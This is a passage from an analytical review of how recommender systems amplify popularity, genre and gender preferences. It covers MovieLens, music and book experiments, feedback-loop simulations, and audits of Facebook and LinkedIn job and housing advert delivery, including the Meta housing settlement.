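The most popular 0.6% of items filled more than 63% of the recommendation places. In all three datasets, a small set of hits that accounted for 20% of interactions made up over 40% of the recommendations.

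These totals don't show that any one user got too many hits. Some people mostly want hits, so *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) compares the popularity of each user's recommendations with that of the items in their history. Part of the Douban gap could come from heavy users, who account for a larger share of the interactions than of the recommendations and may explore more obscure items. They probably don't explain most of it, since four-fifths of the catalogue had almost disappeared from the recommendations.

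*When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) provides further evidence that obscure items depend on the weaker layers. The paper studies principal component analysis, which here amounts to keeping a table's strongest layers and discarding the rest. Its data cover 1,867 users of the music service LastFM and 1,529 artists. The researchers counted how many layers the method needed to halve the error in reconstructing each artist's listening figures. The most popular 10% of artists needed 78 on average, and the least popular 10% needed 455. For one artist, Claudia Leitte, getting the error below 20% took more than 1,000 layers.

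Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad also found a problem for popular artists, because some strong layers each described one such artist almost exclusively. Such a layer can reproduce who already listens to that artist, but it can't predict who else would, because it doesn't link the artist to any others. They prove an extreme version of this for a service that grows while each obscure item keeps only a fixed number of fans. If the method keeps as many layers as there are popular items, every user's score for every obscure item tends to zero, and the scores for popular items become copies of the existing data, so a popular item can dominate the scores without being recommended to the people who would enjoy it most.

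### Does a user's past mix distort the scores?

The spectral account starts from the popularity of individual items. In *Deconfounded Recommendation for Alleviating Bias Amplification*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021) start from categories, such as genres, and look for a cause in each user's history. In their example, 70% of the films a user has watched are action films, but action films make up 90% of the recommendations.

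One proposed explanation is a confounder, a factor that influences two things and so distorts the apparent effect of one on the other. Here the confounder is the mix of genres in the user's history. It shapes the user's embedding, because training fits the embedding to that history, and it also affects the score through the user's general liking for a genre. A mediocre action film can then outscore an excellent romance because the user has watched a lot of action, even if the romance would suit the user just as well.

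In symbols, an ordinary model estimates the chance of a click as $P(Y \mid u, i, M(d_u, u))$. Here *u* is the user's embedding, *i* is the item's, $d_u$ is the user's past mix and *M* is the liking for each genre that the model infers from the two. Wang and colleagues would replace this with an average over all the mixes *d* found among users, weighted by how common each one is:

$$\sum_{d} P(d)\, P(Y \mid u, i, M(d, u))$$

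This is called a backdoor adjustment. If that account is right, it removes the advantage that an action film gets only because this user's history is full of action films.

Wang and colleagues' direct evidence is a plot from a model trained on MovieLens 1M. Among films the user had rated the same, such as four stars, the model gave higher scores to those from the majority genre. The plot fits their account, but a model with no confounding could produce it too. A model given only a user's click rates, 6% for action and 4% for romance, would score an action film above a romance even if the user went on to enjoy both equally, because its information is incomplete and a taste for action is evidence about an action film the user hasn't seen. Wang and colleagues accept this for people with stable tastes, and apply less of the adjustment to users whose mix of genres has changed little over time.

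The adjustment also relies on extrapolation. A user's history determines the mix, so each user's embedding occurs in the data with only one mix. The model has to use data from other people to estimate how the same user would respond with a different history, and this estimate depends on the form of the model as well as on the data.

Lin and colleagues object to this whole line of work. In their view, researchers assume that their diagram of causes and effects is correct without examining how training produces the supposed influence. They also say that unmeasured factors could make the diagram wrong, and that other researchers have drawn different ones. The objection is fair, because the adjustment is mathematically valid only if the diagram is correct. Wang and colleagues mention a more direct test, which would deliberately alter users' embeddings and record the response, but they consider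 it too costly and likely to spoil the service for users. Their remedy did improve accuracy, but this doesn't confirm the theory behind it, because the remedy could have worked for other reasons.

In *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to treating popularity as an outside influence. They trace popularity bias to a common training method called Bayesian pairwise ranking, which repeatedly takes a user, an item the user has chosen and an item the user hasn't, and adjusts the embeddings so that the chosen item scores higher. Each step pulls the chosen item's embedding towards the user's, so the total pull on an item is proportional to its popularity multiplied by the average embedding of the users who chose it.

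When a hit has a large and varied audience, the average of that audience is close to the average of all users. Training therefore pulls hits strongly in nearly the same direction, while it pulls each obscure film weakly towards its own small audience. Liu, Yin and colleagues define a popularity direction as the difference between the average embeddings of the most and least popular items. In a model trained on MovieLens 1M, an item's position along this direction had a correlation of 0.99 with its popularity. Some correlation was inevitable because they used popularity to define the direction, but that definition did not guarantee an almost perfectly linear relationship across the catalogue.

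This explanation assumes that a film with a large audience has an audience typical of all users. But a film can be a hit because nearly all the men on a service watch it and hardly any of the women do, and it will then pull towards the average man rather than the average user. The explanation also covers only this type of training, whereas Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with other training objectives.

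### From popular items to groups of people

The theorems about popularity do not involve gender, race or any other sensitive attribute. They apply to a social group only if its members prefer items that are rarer in the data, or if the items that represent the group are rarer.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) study the most extreme such case in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* They assume that a majority and a minority like completely different items, and that every layer describing the majority's tastes is stronger than every layer describing the minority's. They prove that if the model keeps only the majority's layers, every majority user gets a favourite item and every minority user gets a popular item that they don't like. In the small table, a model that keeps only one layer scores films A and B correctly for the four users. It scores all four films at zero for the other two users, who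 get A or B because the proof assumes that ties go to the most popular item.

Missing data can produce the same result. Fedorova and colleagues show that if the service never observes the ratings that reveal what the minority likes, the simplest table that fits the remaining data contains zeros for all the minority's items. In one of their examples, two missing entries out of 100 are enough to cause this.

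Real groups overlap in their tastes, and Fedorova and colleagues extend their results to some cases of overlap. They also used data from the review site Goodreads to train a book recommender built on a small language model. It mostly recommended popular books to readers who preferred niche ones. This supports the theory outside its strict assumptions, but the experiment grouped readers by taste, not by gender or ethnicity.

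In the proof, "majority" refers to the strength of a group's layers, which depends on how much its members watch as well as how many of them there are. A small group of heavy viewers can therefore outweigh a larger group of light viewers. If three heavy viewers all like the same four films, their layer has a strength of √12, or about 3.46. The layer for the four users in the small table has a strength of only 2.83, so a model with room for one layer would serve the three heavy viewers instead.

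Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that the popularity direction is the direction of the average user. If so, group size also affects that direction. On a service where nine in ten users are men, the average user's tastes are mostly men's tastes. Hits will then tend to be men's favourites, and a model that favours hits will recommend them to women as well. This is an inference from the theory, which Liu, Yin and colleagues did not test on groups of men and women.

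Amplifying popularity can shrink the difference between groups. Suppose that action makes up 70% of men's viewing and 30% of women's, and that the model recommends the same hits to everyone. If half of the hits are action films, men and women both get 50%, and the model has dampened each group's preference. If 80% are action films, both get 80%, and the model has slightly amplified the men's preference and reversed the women's. A test that checked only whether men and women received different lists would find no difference in either case.

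## Controlled tests on synthetic and public data

In theory, a recommendation model can exaggerate, shrink or reverse a group's preference, depending on the data and on how the model learns. To find out which happens, researchers train their own models on artificial data or public records such as MovieLens, then compare the recommendations with the data. They know everything that went into the model, unlike someone looking at a screenshot from Walmart or Facebook. But nobody receives the recommendations, so researchers can't use these tests to learn how people would respond to them.

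### A thousand artificial users

Tsintzou and colleagues tested bias disparity on 1,000 synthetic users and two categories of 500 synthetic items. Half of the users favoured one category and half favoured the other. Each user selected about 50 items, and the nearest-neighbour method then recommended ten new ones to each user. The results are averages over ten repetitions.

The researchers raised the favoured category's share of each group's selections from 50% to 100% in steps of five points. Until that share reached about 60%, the category's share of the recommendations held steady or shrank. Above that it grew sharply, and at 80% the model recommended each group only items from its favoured category.

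The threshold depends on who a user's neighbours are. When preferences are mild, users have neighbours from both groups, whose tastes partly cancel out, but when they are strong, most neighbours come from the user's own group. Suppose the preference is 70%, so that 7% of the group has chosen each item in the favoured category and 3% has chosen each item in the other. Among 50 neighbours from that group, an average of 3.5 have chosen a given favoured item and 1.5 have chosen a given item from the other category. The items chosen by the most neighbours fill the list, and most are from the favoured category. With 200 neighbours the averages are 14 and 6, so fewer items from the other category get into the list by chance. Consistent with this, Tsintzou and colleagues found that using more neighbours increased the skew.

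When half of the users had no preference, the other half's preference grew more than when the two halves had opposite preferences. The neutral users also began to receive more of the favoured category. When the two groups have opposite preferences of 70%, the categories are equally popular overall. If one group is neutral instead, each item in the favoured category attracts 6% of all users on average, and each of the other items attracts 4%.

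Group size also affected the results. When both groups had a 70% preference for their favoured category, a group that made up 30% of users or less was recommended less of that category than it had chosen, because the majority's preference shifted its recommendations in the opposite direction. When the smaller group made up 35% or more, the model amplified both groups' preferences. When the majority had no preference, the model amplified the minority's preference once the minority made up about 20% of users, and even a 5% minority skewed the majority's recommendations.

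These thresholds are specific to this set-up. The artificial users choose at random within a category, so the data contain no hits or sub-genres. Category size also affected the results. When one category made up 60% to 70% of the catalogue, the model steered a group that mildly favoured that category towards the other one.

### Action and romance on MovieLens

Tsintzou and colleagues also tested the method on real ratings, using the 981 men and 278 women in MovieLens 1M who had rated at least 90 action or romance films. Measured by preference ratio, romance fell from 29% of the men's ratings to 14% of their recommendations, so action rose from about 71% to 86%. The women slightly favoured romance, which made up 51% of their ratings but only 42% of their recommendations. The bias disparity for women was +17% for action and −17% for romance.

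This resembles the artificial experiment in which a neutral group adopted the other group's preference. To check whether this happened only because men outnumbered women, the researchers repeated the test with a random sample of 278 men. The women's disparity for action fell to +11%. Tsintzou and colleagues concluded that group imbalance didn't explain the changes, but their figures suggest it explained about a third of the women's shift. That estimate is rough because it relies on a single random sample of men.

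*Crank up the volume* extended the test to eight models, using the same 278 women and 981 men. Two were neighbour methods. UserKNN finds similar users, and ItemKNN finds films similar to those in the user's history. Most of the others were forms of matrix factorisation. BiasedMF and SVD++ learn to predict star ratings, while WRMF learns mainly from which films people chose to rate.

The table shows six of the models. The disparity columns add the absolute values of the action and romance disparities. The last column gives nDCG, which measures how well a model ranks the films that users rated. A perfect list scores 1.

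| Model | Effect on the share of action films | Disparity for women | Disparity for men | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | Raised it | 2.52 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| ItemKNN | Raised it | 2.10 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| UserKNN | Raised it | 0.75 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| WRMF | Changed it little | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| BiasedMF | Pushed it towards half | 1.23 | 2.66 | 0.20 |
| SVD++ | Pushed it towards half | 0.80 | 2.36 | 0.17 |

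The neighbour methods amplified the men's preference for action films and skewed the women's recommendations towards action, though the women had shown no such preference. BiasedMF and SVD++ instead reduced the share of action films recommended to men. *Crank up the volume* presents the results of these two methods as fairer to women, who would get fewer unwanted action films.

The last column shows that BiasedMF and SVD++ ranked films far worse than a list of the most popular films did. The catalogue contained 468 action films and 436 romances, so picking at random would give everybody a list with about 52% action. A model that has learned little about its users will therefore appear to dampen their preferences, which may explain the results for these two models. The most accurate of the eight models, BPR (Bayesian personalised ranking, which trains by comparing chosen items with unchosen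 ones), scored 0.62 and had moderate disparities of 0.29 for women and 0.68 for men.

The disparity figures of 2.10 and 2.52 also need care, because they must be averages over individual women. The women's ratings were split almost evenly between the two genres, so if the calculation had pooled them, the two disparities could not have added up to more than about 2.01. Averaging over individuals gives great weight to people with lopsided histories, because a rise from 10% to 60% action counts as +500%.

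A second experiment compared crime and science fiction. Men and women had similar preferences, both choosing about twice as much science fiction as crime. The neighbour methods amplified that preference, BiasedMF and SVD++ dampened it, and the differences between men and women were small enough to be due to chance. This supports the view that the models respond to patterns in the data rather than to gender itself. However, the paper reports 37,897 ratings from 1,594 people who each gave at least 50. That many people would have given at least 79,700 ratings, so either the 50-rating minimum or the total must be wrong.

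### Musicians and authors

The same method can measure whether a model favours items made by men. In *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020), Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues applied it to two sets of listening records from the music service Last.fm. About 82% of the artists whose gender they could identify were men. Every model they tested increased the share of male artists. A list of the most popular artists increased it most, while the neighbour method and a form of matrix factorisation increased it least.

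The researchers, based at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, then selected listeners for whom women made up more than 60% of the artists they played. For these listeners, the models increased the share of female artists instead. There were only 100 such listeners in one dataset and 400 in the other, but the reversal is good evidence that the models exaggerated whichever preference was dominant.

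The design probably understates how much a model could change what people hear. For each listener, the researchers hid ten artists from the model and then had it recommend five of them. If eight of the ten were men, even a model that always preferred women would have to recommend at least three men. A real service chooses from its whole catalogue, including artists the listener has never played.

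The results for books were more mixed. Ekstrand and Kluver (2018), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, sampled 1,000 readers each from Amazon, the reading site GoodReads and the book-swapping community BookCrossing. Each model recommended 50 books to each reader. The table shows the average share of books by women, counting only authors of known gender, for models trained on which books people had chosen, not on their ratings.

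| | Amazon | BookCrossing | GoodReads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' histories | 39% | 41% | 45% |
| UserKNN | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| ItemKNN | 37% | 45% | 49% |
| Matrix factorisation | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| BPR | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Most of the changes are small, and they go in both directions. ItemKNN had amplified men's preference for action films, but it recommended more books by women than readers had chosen on GoodReads and fewer on Amazon. Readers who had chosen more books by women were generally recommended more of them.

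On GoodReads, BPR left the average share of women at 45%, but the standard deviation across readers rose from 27 percentage points in their histories to 32 in their lists. Some readers evidently got lists that were more one-sided than their reading, in one direction or the other, and these differences cancelled out in the average.

When the models learned from star ratings instead, women's share usually fell. On GoodReads, UserKNN reduced it from 45% to 36%. On BookCrossing, matrix factorisation reduced it from 41% to 29%, but that model barely personalised its recommendations, with only 69 different books recommended across all 1,000 readers. Most of the models trained on star ratings were also very inaccurate. As on MovieLens, some of the largest distortions came from models that performed too poorly to be useful.

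### Popularity gives steadier results

Tests of popularity bias agree more often than tests of genre or gender. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) brings together several years of experiments on music, films and anime. Its measure, popularity lift, works like bias disparity. It is the relative change in the average popularity of items from a group's histories to its recommendations. Kowald divided the users of each service into three groups of 1,000 by how much they liked popular items, and tested UserKNN and a form of matrix factorisation. Popularity lift was positive in all 18 comparisons.

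On MovieLens, UserKNN raised average popularity by 64% for people with niche tastes and by 20% for people who already liked hits. The anime data showed the same pattern, but on Last.fm the niche group had the smallest increase, which Kowald attributes to the very large number of artists. As with bias disparity, a low starting point inflates the relative change, so if everyone receives the same hits, the niche group will always show the largest increase. Prediction errors provide separate evidence that the niche group is worse off on MovieLens. UserKNN's predictions missed that group's ratings by 0.80 stars on average, compared with 0.72 for people who preferred hits.

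Popular items also tend to have higher ratings, which gives them a second advantage in models that learn from ratings. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, confirmed this pattern in data on films, books, restaurants and local businesses. On MovieLens, about 20% of the films receive about 65% of the ratings, and high ratings are concentrated on the popular films.

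One experiment tested how ratings affect the exposure of popular items by changing their highest ratings to the lowest possible rating, keeping the number of ratings the same, and retraining the model. The recommendations then covered more of the catalogue but became less accurate. This shows that popular items owe some of their exposure to high ratings as well as to the number of people who rate them. The experiment can't show how much of that exposure is due to inflated ratings, because changing five stars to one does more than remove inflation. It makes the item look strongly disliked, and some popular films may deserve their five stars.

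Lists of popular items can amplify sensitive content too. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, combined MovieLens with content warnings from the website Does the Dog Die?, whose users vote on whether a film contains content such as hate speech or the death of a parent. For each of 1,000 people, they compared how common each warning was in the top 100 recommendations and in the person's history. A list of the films with the highest average ratings amplified warnings the most. Matrix factorisation amplified them the least, and on average recommended fewer films with warnings than people had chosen. Personalised recommendations also amplified warnings the least on a collection of fan fiction.

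Kovacs and colleagues explain the MovieLens result by arguing that many warnings are associated with popularity, but in their data seven of the ten most common warnings were associated with lower average ratings. Their matrix factorisation model was also weak. On MovieLens, only about 2 in every 1,000 of its top-ten recommendations matched a film the user had rated highly in the hidden test data. The warnings could help researchers measure exposure to racism or hate speech, but each warning describes a single film, so researchers can't use them to detect when two harmless films are insulting as a pair.

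### When recommendations become new data

A single round of recommendations can't show whether a skew keeps growing, so researchers simulate the feedback loop. They assume that users accept some of the recommendations. They then add these to the data, retrain the model and repeat the process.

Tsintzou and colleagues ran five rounds of recommendations with two artificial groups of equal size and opposite tastes. Preferences that started below 60% weakened, and those at 60% stayed about the same. Stronger preferences grew, and the two groups drifted apart.

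Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, ran 20 rounds of recommendations on MovieLens 1M with UserKNN, BPR and a list of the most popular films. Over the rounds, all three recommended increasingly popular films and fewer distinct titles. Men's and women's genre mixes became more alike. Women's mix moved further from its starting point than men's and ended up closer to the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's choices.

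The paper describes this as stronger amplification for women, who were the minority with 28% of the users and 25% of the ratings. But the model amplified the dominance of popular films, and women's own genre preferences became weaker, as they did in a single round in Tsintzou and colleagues' MovieLens test. The groups moved apart in one simulation and together in the other. These results are compatible because equal groups with opposed tastes can each reinforce their own, whereas on MovieLens men supplied three-quarters of the ratings.

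Some of the difference between men and women probably arises because the women had rated fewer films, 144 on average compared with 174 for the men, so the same number of accepted films makes up a larger part of a woman's history.

Mansoury and colleagues also give a formula for the growth in popularity. If the data contain *D* interactions, users accept *K* recommendations in a round, and the recommended items are more popular than those in the data by an amount θ, the average popularity of the data rises by:

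$$\frac{K\theta}{D+K}$$

The derivation assumes that θ is positive in every round, so it doesn't prove that popularity bias must grow. It shows that the result depends strongly on *K*. On MovieLens 1M, the average rises by 0.6% of θ in the first round if each person accepts one film, and by about 4% if each accepts seven.

### How the acceptance rule drives the result

In both simulations, the researchers had to decide which recommendations the simulated users would accept. Tsintzou and colleagues set the probability of accepting an item to its score divided by the score of the top item on the list. Users therefore always accepted the top recommendation, and accepted about seven of the ten in each round.

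A user who accepts seven films per round for five rounds adds 35 films, which is a lot for someone who started with 50. Suppose 35 of the original 50 are action films and the model recommends only action films. After the five rounds, 70 of the user's 85 films are action, and the share of action has risen from 70% to 82%. If the user accepted one film per round, the share would reach only 73%.

Mansoury and colleagues based acceptance on an item's position in the list. The probability of accepting the item in position *r* was:

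$$P(\text{accept}) = e^{\alpha r}$$

The paper specifies only that α is negative, but its value greatly affects how many recommendations a user accepts. From a list of ten films, a user accepts six on average when α is −0.1 and about 0.6 when α is −1.

Neither rule depends on what the user would enjoy. A user might like action and romance equally but get a list of seven action films and three romances. If she accepts films from both genres at the same rate, 70% of the new entries in her history will be action films, which creates a feedback loop because the model's error becomes part of the data used to estimate her taste. If she instead accepts 30% of the action films and 70% of the romances to offset the imbalance, she will add 2.1 of each on average, so her history will stay balanced and no loop will form, even though the list is equally skewed.

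UserKNN also needs a rating for each accepted film, so Mansoury and colleagues generated one with a formula. It takes the user's average rating, adds the film's average multiplied by the standard deviation of the user's ratings, adds random noise, and limits the result to between one and five stars. Applied as printed, the formula would give nearly every film five stars. For a user who averages 3.6 stars with a standard deviation of 1, and a film that averages 3.5, the result is 7.1 before the noise and the limit. UserKNN would then be trained on data in which users gave top ratings to nearly everything it recommended. BPR and the list of popular films don't use rating values, so this problem can't explain their results.

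The simulated users also have no other way to find films, such as a friend's suggestion, a search or an advertisement. Mansoury and colleagues suggest testing other rules for how users choose, such as accepting only the first item or accepting items at random. Until someone compares such rules with how people behave, the simulations can show the direction in which a feedback loop can shift recommendations, but not how fast it does so on a real service.

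### Why the findings conflict

The studies disagree most sharply about neighbour methods. *Crank up the volume* found that these methods amplified preferences the most consistently, but Mansoury and Burke found that they did better than other models on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

Mansoury and Burke used both bias disparity and average disparity. Average disparity compares how far men's and women's recommendations have moved from their histories in each category. If a model recommends ten extra action films to each group, the average disparity for action is zero, however much the model has amplified both groups' preference for action. A method can therefore do well on average disparity and badly on bias disparity.

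Other measures don't show the direction of a change. The 2020 simulation and Kowald's study both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two mixes of genres are identical and positive when they differ. For a user whose history is 70% action, it is 0.07 if the model amplifies the preference by recommending 85% action, and 0.05 if the model dampens it by recommending 55%.

The models in the Yelp study also differed in accuracy. Mansoury and Burke compared models within each family at the same ranking quality, but the neighbour methods reached an nDCG of about 0.074 and the others only 0.023. They left BiasedMF and SVD++ out of the main comparison because they either ranked too poorly or recommended nothing from the ten favourite categories. Mansoury and Burke attribute the neighbour methods' success to the data, which were dense and included only heavy reviewers.

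Mansoury and Burke got that density by keeping only people and businesses with at least 40 reviews each, which left 1,355 people and 1,272 businesses. The MovieLens tests with the 90-rating minimum kept 23% of the men but only 16% of the women. These results describe people with long histories, but a model has to rely most on group averages for people with short histories.

Public datasets often lack the traits that researchers want to study. Yelp doesn't give users' genders, so Mansoury and Burke guessed them from first names with an online tool. Ekstrand and Kluver matched book authors to library records, but on GoodReads they could establish the author's gender for only 35% of the books, and the records listed gender only as male or female. Shakespeare and colleagues identified the gender of about 30% of musical artists. If the unidentified women are more obscure than the unidentified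 men, for example, the measured gender shares will be wrong in both the data and the recommendations.

A deeper problem is observation bias. The data include only films that people came across and chose to rate, and MovieLens influences what they come across by recommending films. If it had shown a man mostly action films, 70% of his ratings might be for action even if he would enjoy romance just as much. A model that recommended equal numbers of each would match his taste, but measured by bias disparity, it would appear to dampen his preference for action.

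The same gap affects measures of accuracy. Researchers usually hide some of a user's ratings and check whether the model recommends those films. If the model instead recommends a romance that the user would have loved but never saw, the test counts it as a miss. The test therefore favours models that reproduce past viewing patterns. A few datasets avoid this problem by including people's ratings of randomly chosen items. Petrov (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in Recommender Systems*, notes that researchers seldom use these datasets to test methods for making recommendations fairer, and found that only some such methods performed better on them.

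Work since 2025 has strengthened the evidence that common models amplify popularity across several kinds of media. It has given less support to any general rule about which models amplify a group's taste. Much of this work still relies on MovieLens and on older methods such as UserKNN and matrix factorisation, which are far simpler than the staged and single-model systems that companies such as Kuaishou and Yandex now use. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) does connect a simple model to a real service. It used automated accounts to collect political recommendations from YouTube, then built a basic collaborative filtering model that reproduced the gender differences in them. Collaborative filtering is therefore enough to produce such differences, although YouTube's own system may produce them in another way.

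## Audits of deployed systems from outside the company

Tests on public data can't show how a company's own model affects real users. Outsiders have no copy of that model, but several platforms sell adverts to anyone and report who saw them, and researchers have used this service to audit the platforms. Advert delivery is a kind of recommendation, because the platform scores adverts for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. The stakes are higher for job and housing adverts than for film recommendations.

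### How an advert finds its audience

An advertiser writes the advert, sets a budget and chooses a target audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. The budget usually covers only a fraction of these people, and the platform picks which ones. Each time a user has room for an advert, the platform runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to pick the winner:

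$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

An auction can turn a small difference in predicted click rates into a large difference in who sees an advert. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click, and the model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, showing the advert is worth 3 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. If the best rival advert is always worth 2.5 cents, the first advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. The value of rival adverts varies in practice, so the split is rarely that extreme, but the same mechanism filled a whole list with action films when their click rate was only slightly higher.

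To audit this process, researchers buy two adverts with the same budget, target audience and running time, and vary one thing, such as the picture. They then compare the people who saw each advert. Rival advertisers and the time of day affect both adverts alike, so a clear difference in delivery must come from how the platform treats the thing that varied. (Other audits vary a trait that the user states, such as gender, and hold the rest constant.)

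### From bodybuilding to lumber jobs

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts. For many of the tests, they built each target audience by uploading a million random American phone numbers, about 220,000 of which Facebook matched to users. Facebook reported each advert's viewers by gender but not by race, so the researchers estimated race using North Carolina's public voter records, which list it. They targeted only white voters in some parts of the state and only Black voters in others, so a viewer's location indicated their race.

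When the advert and target audience stayed the same and only the budget changed, the share of men among those who saw the advert fell from over 55% on very low budgets to under 45% on high ones. This is probably because advertisers compete harder to reach women, so low-budget adverts lose more of those auctions. The skew would exist even if the platform predicted the same click rate for everyone, so the researchers held the budget constant in their other tests.

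In one comparison, over 75% of the people who saw an advert for bodybuilding were men, and over 90% of those who saw one for cosmetics were women. Most of the gap came from the pictures. With blank images and no text, the two adverts reached audiences that were 48% and 40% male.

Facebook could have shown the bodybuilding advert to more men because men clicked on it early on. To rule that out, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image file still held the picture. When the researchers targeted all US adults, the masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 60% male and the feminine ones about 45%, whether the pictures were visible or transparent. Users couldn't have reacted to differences they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have analysed the pictures and predicted who would be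 interested. This is unusually direct evidence of a cause inside a system that the researchers couldn't inspect.

The effect also appeared with real job listings. Ali and colleagues ran adverts for 11 occupations at the same time, all targeted at the same audience. The users who saw adverts for lumber jobs were over 90% male and over 70% white, while those who saw adverts for janitor jobs were over 65% female and over 75% Black. Women made up 85% of the users shown adverts for supermarket cashier jobs, and Black users made up 75% of those shown adverts for taxi jobs.

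The housing results show how such percentages can mislead. The target audience contained equal numbers of Black and white voters, and adverts for luxury rentals reached an audience that was about 27% white. A generic advert that linked to Google had a similar audience, perhaps because more of the Black voters on the list used Facebook at that time. The advert for cheap houses to buy stood out, with an audience that was 49% white. The platform's effect can therefore be judged only by comparing adverts run side by side, not by comparing each audience with the 50:50 target.

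### Two employers, one kind of job

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed an audit to rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation for gender skew in ad delivery. They advertised pairs of jobs that needed the same skills, at employers or in industries with different proportions of women. Ruling out qualifications matters because US law lets employers take genuine job requirements into account, so a skew that followed qualifications might be legal. A platform could defend the lumber result, for example, by saying that more men than women are qualified to fell trees.

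| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellery shops) |

Anyone qualified to deliver pizzas for Domino's is also qualified to deliver groceries for Instacart. If Facebook showed the Instacart advert to relatively more women than the Domino's advert, qualifications couldn't explain the difference, but a model trained on data that reflected the existing workforces could. The workforce figures are rough. For instance, the one for Domino's comes from a British pay report, although the adverts ran in North Carolina. But the figures only had to be accurate enough for predicting which advert of each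 pair would reach more women.

Imana and colleagues ran each pair of job adverts three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021, with a budget of $50 per advert. They set both platforms to find people likely to apply. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant skew, and the driver and engineer adverts skewed in the same direction as the companies' workforces. When the researchers set Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps narrowed but seven of the nine comparisons were still significant, so targeting likely applicants explained only part of the skew.

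On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was statistically significant, and only barely. The paper calls the direction of this difference surprising, but it describes more women seeing the jewellery advert, as the researchers had predicted. Nine tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive, so this result is weak evidence either way.

The other eight comparisons don't show that LinkedIn treated men and women alike, though it may well have skewed its adverts less than Facebook did. LinkedIn didn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from their county, and LinkedIn hid the county for 31% to 44% of the views in the trials for which the paper gives a breakdown. In one driver trial, women accounted for 233 of the 474 identifiable views of the Domino's advert (49%) and 232 of the 426 for Instacart (54%). The five-point gap is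 in the predicted direction but too small to be statistically significant with so few views. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points in that direction to one point in the other.

### The American settlement with Meta

In 2019, the US housing department accused Facebook of discriminatory advertising. Ali and colleagues report that the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system was at fault. The Justice Department took over the case and sued in June 2022, alleging that Meta's algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected traits to decide who would receive housing adverts. Meta settled immediately and agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to change how it delivered housing adverts and to stop targeting them with a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing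 contacts.

The result was the Variance Reduction System, which Meta also chose to apply to adverts for jobs and credit. For each advert, the system compares two sets of percentages. One is each group's share of the times that Facebook showed the advert. The other is each group's share of all the adverts that Facebook showed to the eligible audience, meaning the active users who fit the advertiser's targeting, over the previous 30 days. If *d* is a group's share for this advert and *e* is its eligible share, then:

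$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} |e_g - d_g|$$

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, and men receive 40% of the showings and women 60%, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring each group's share of the showings closer to its share of the eligible audience. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postal codes.

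Zero variance means that the advert reaches men and women in proportion to the adverts they normally see, whatever they have clicked on before. Bias disparity instead compares recommendations with a group's past choices. Zero variance is a sensible aim for housing, because the purpose is to give people an equal chance to see the offer rather than to match their past behaviour.

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that Meta had to keep variance by sex at or below 10% on 91.7% of housing adverts, and variance by estimated race at or below 10% on 81.0%. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five compliance reports by the end of 2024. The consultancy Guidehouse produced them as the independent reviewer.

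Meeting these targets doesn't guarantee that more people hear about homes. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system counts how many times an advert is shown, not how many people see it. If Facebook shows an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance is zero. Facebook could also reduce variance by showing an advert to fewer men without showing it to more women.

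Another weakness is that the targets give every advert above a minimum size the same weight. If 92 adverts had 1,000 showings each and eight had a million each, Meta could meet the 91.7% target by correcting only the 92 small adverts, which would account for about 1% of all showings. The Justice Department states that the system operates on all housing adverts, and nobody has shown that Meta leaves out the large ones, but the targets would not reveal it if Meta did. Guidehouse, which Meta pays, calculates variance from totals that Meta supplies and doesn't run test adverts of its own.

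In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues bought real adverts in pairs, with and without Meta's system. The system reduced variance, as Meta had promised, but the adverts cost more per person reached, so fewer people learned of the opportunity for the same budget. When the researchers instead split the advertiser's budget between demographic groups, the adverts reached more people in every group and cost less than under Meta's system. Fairer delivery therefore did not require the extra cost, which resulted from Meta's design.
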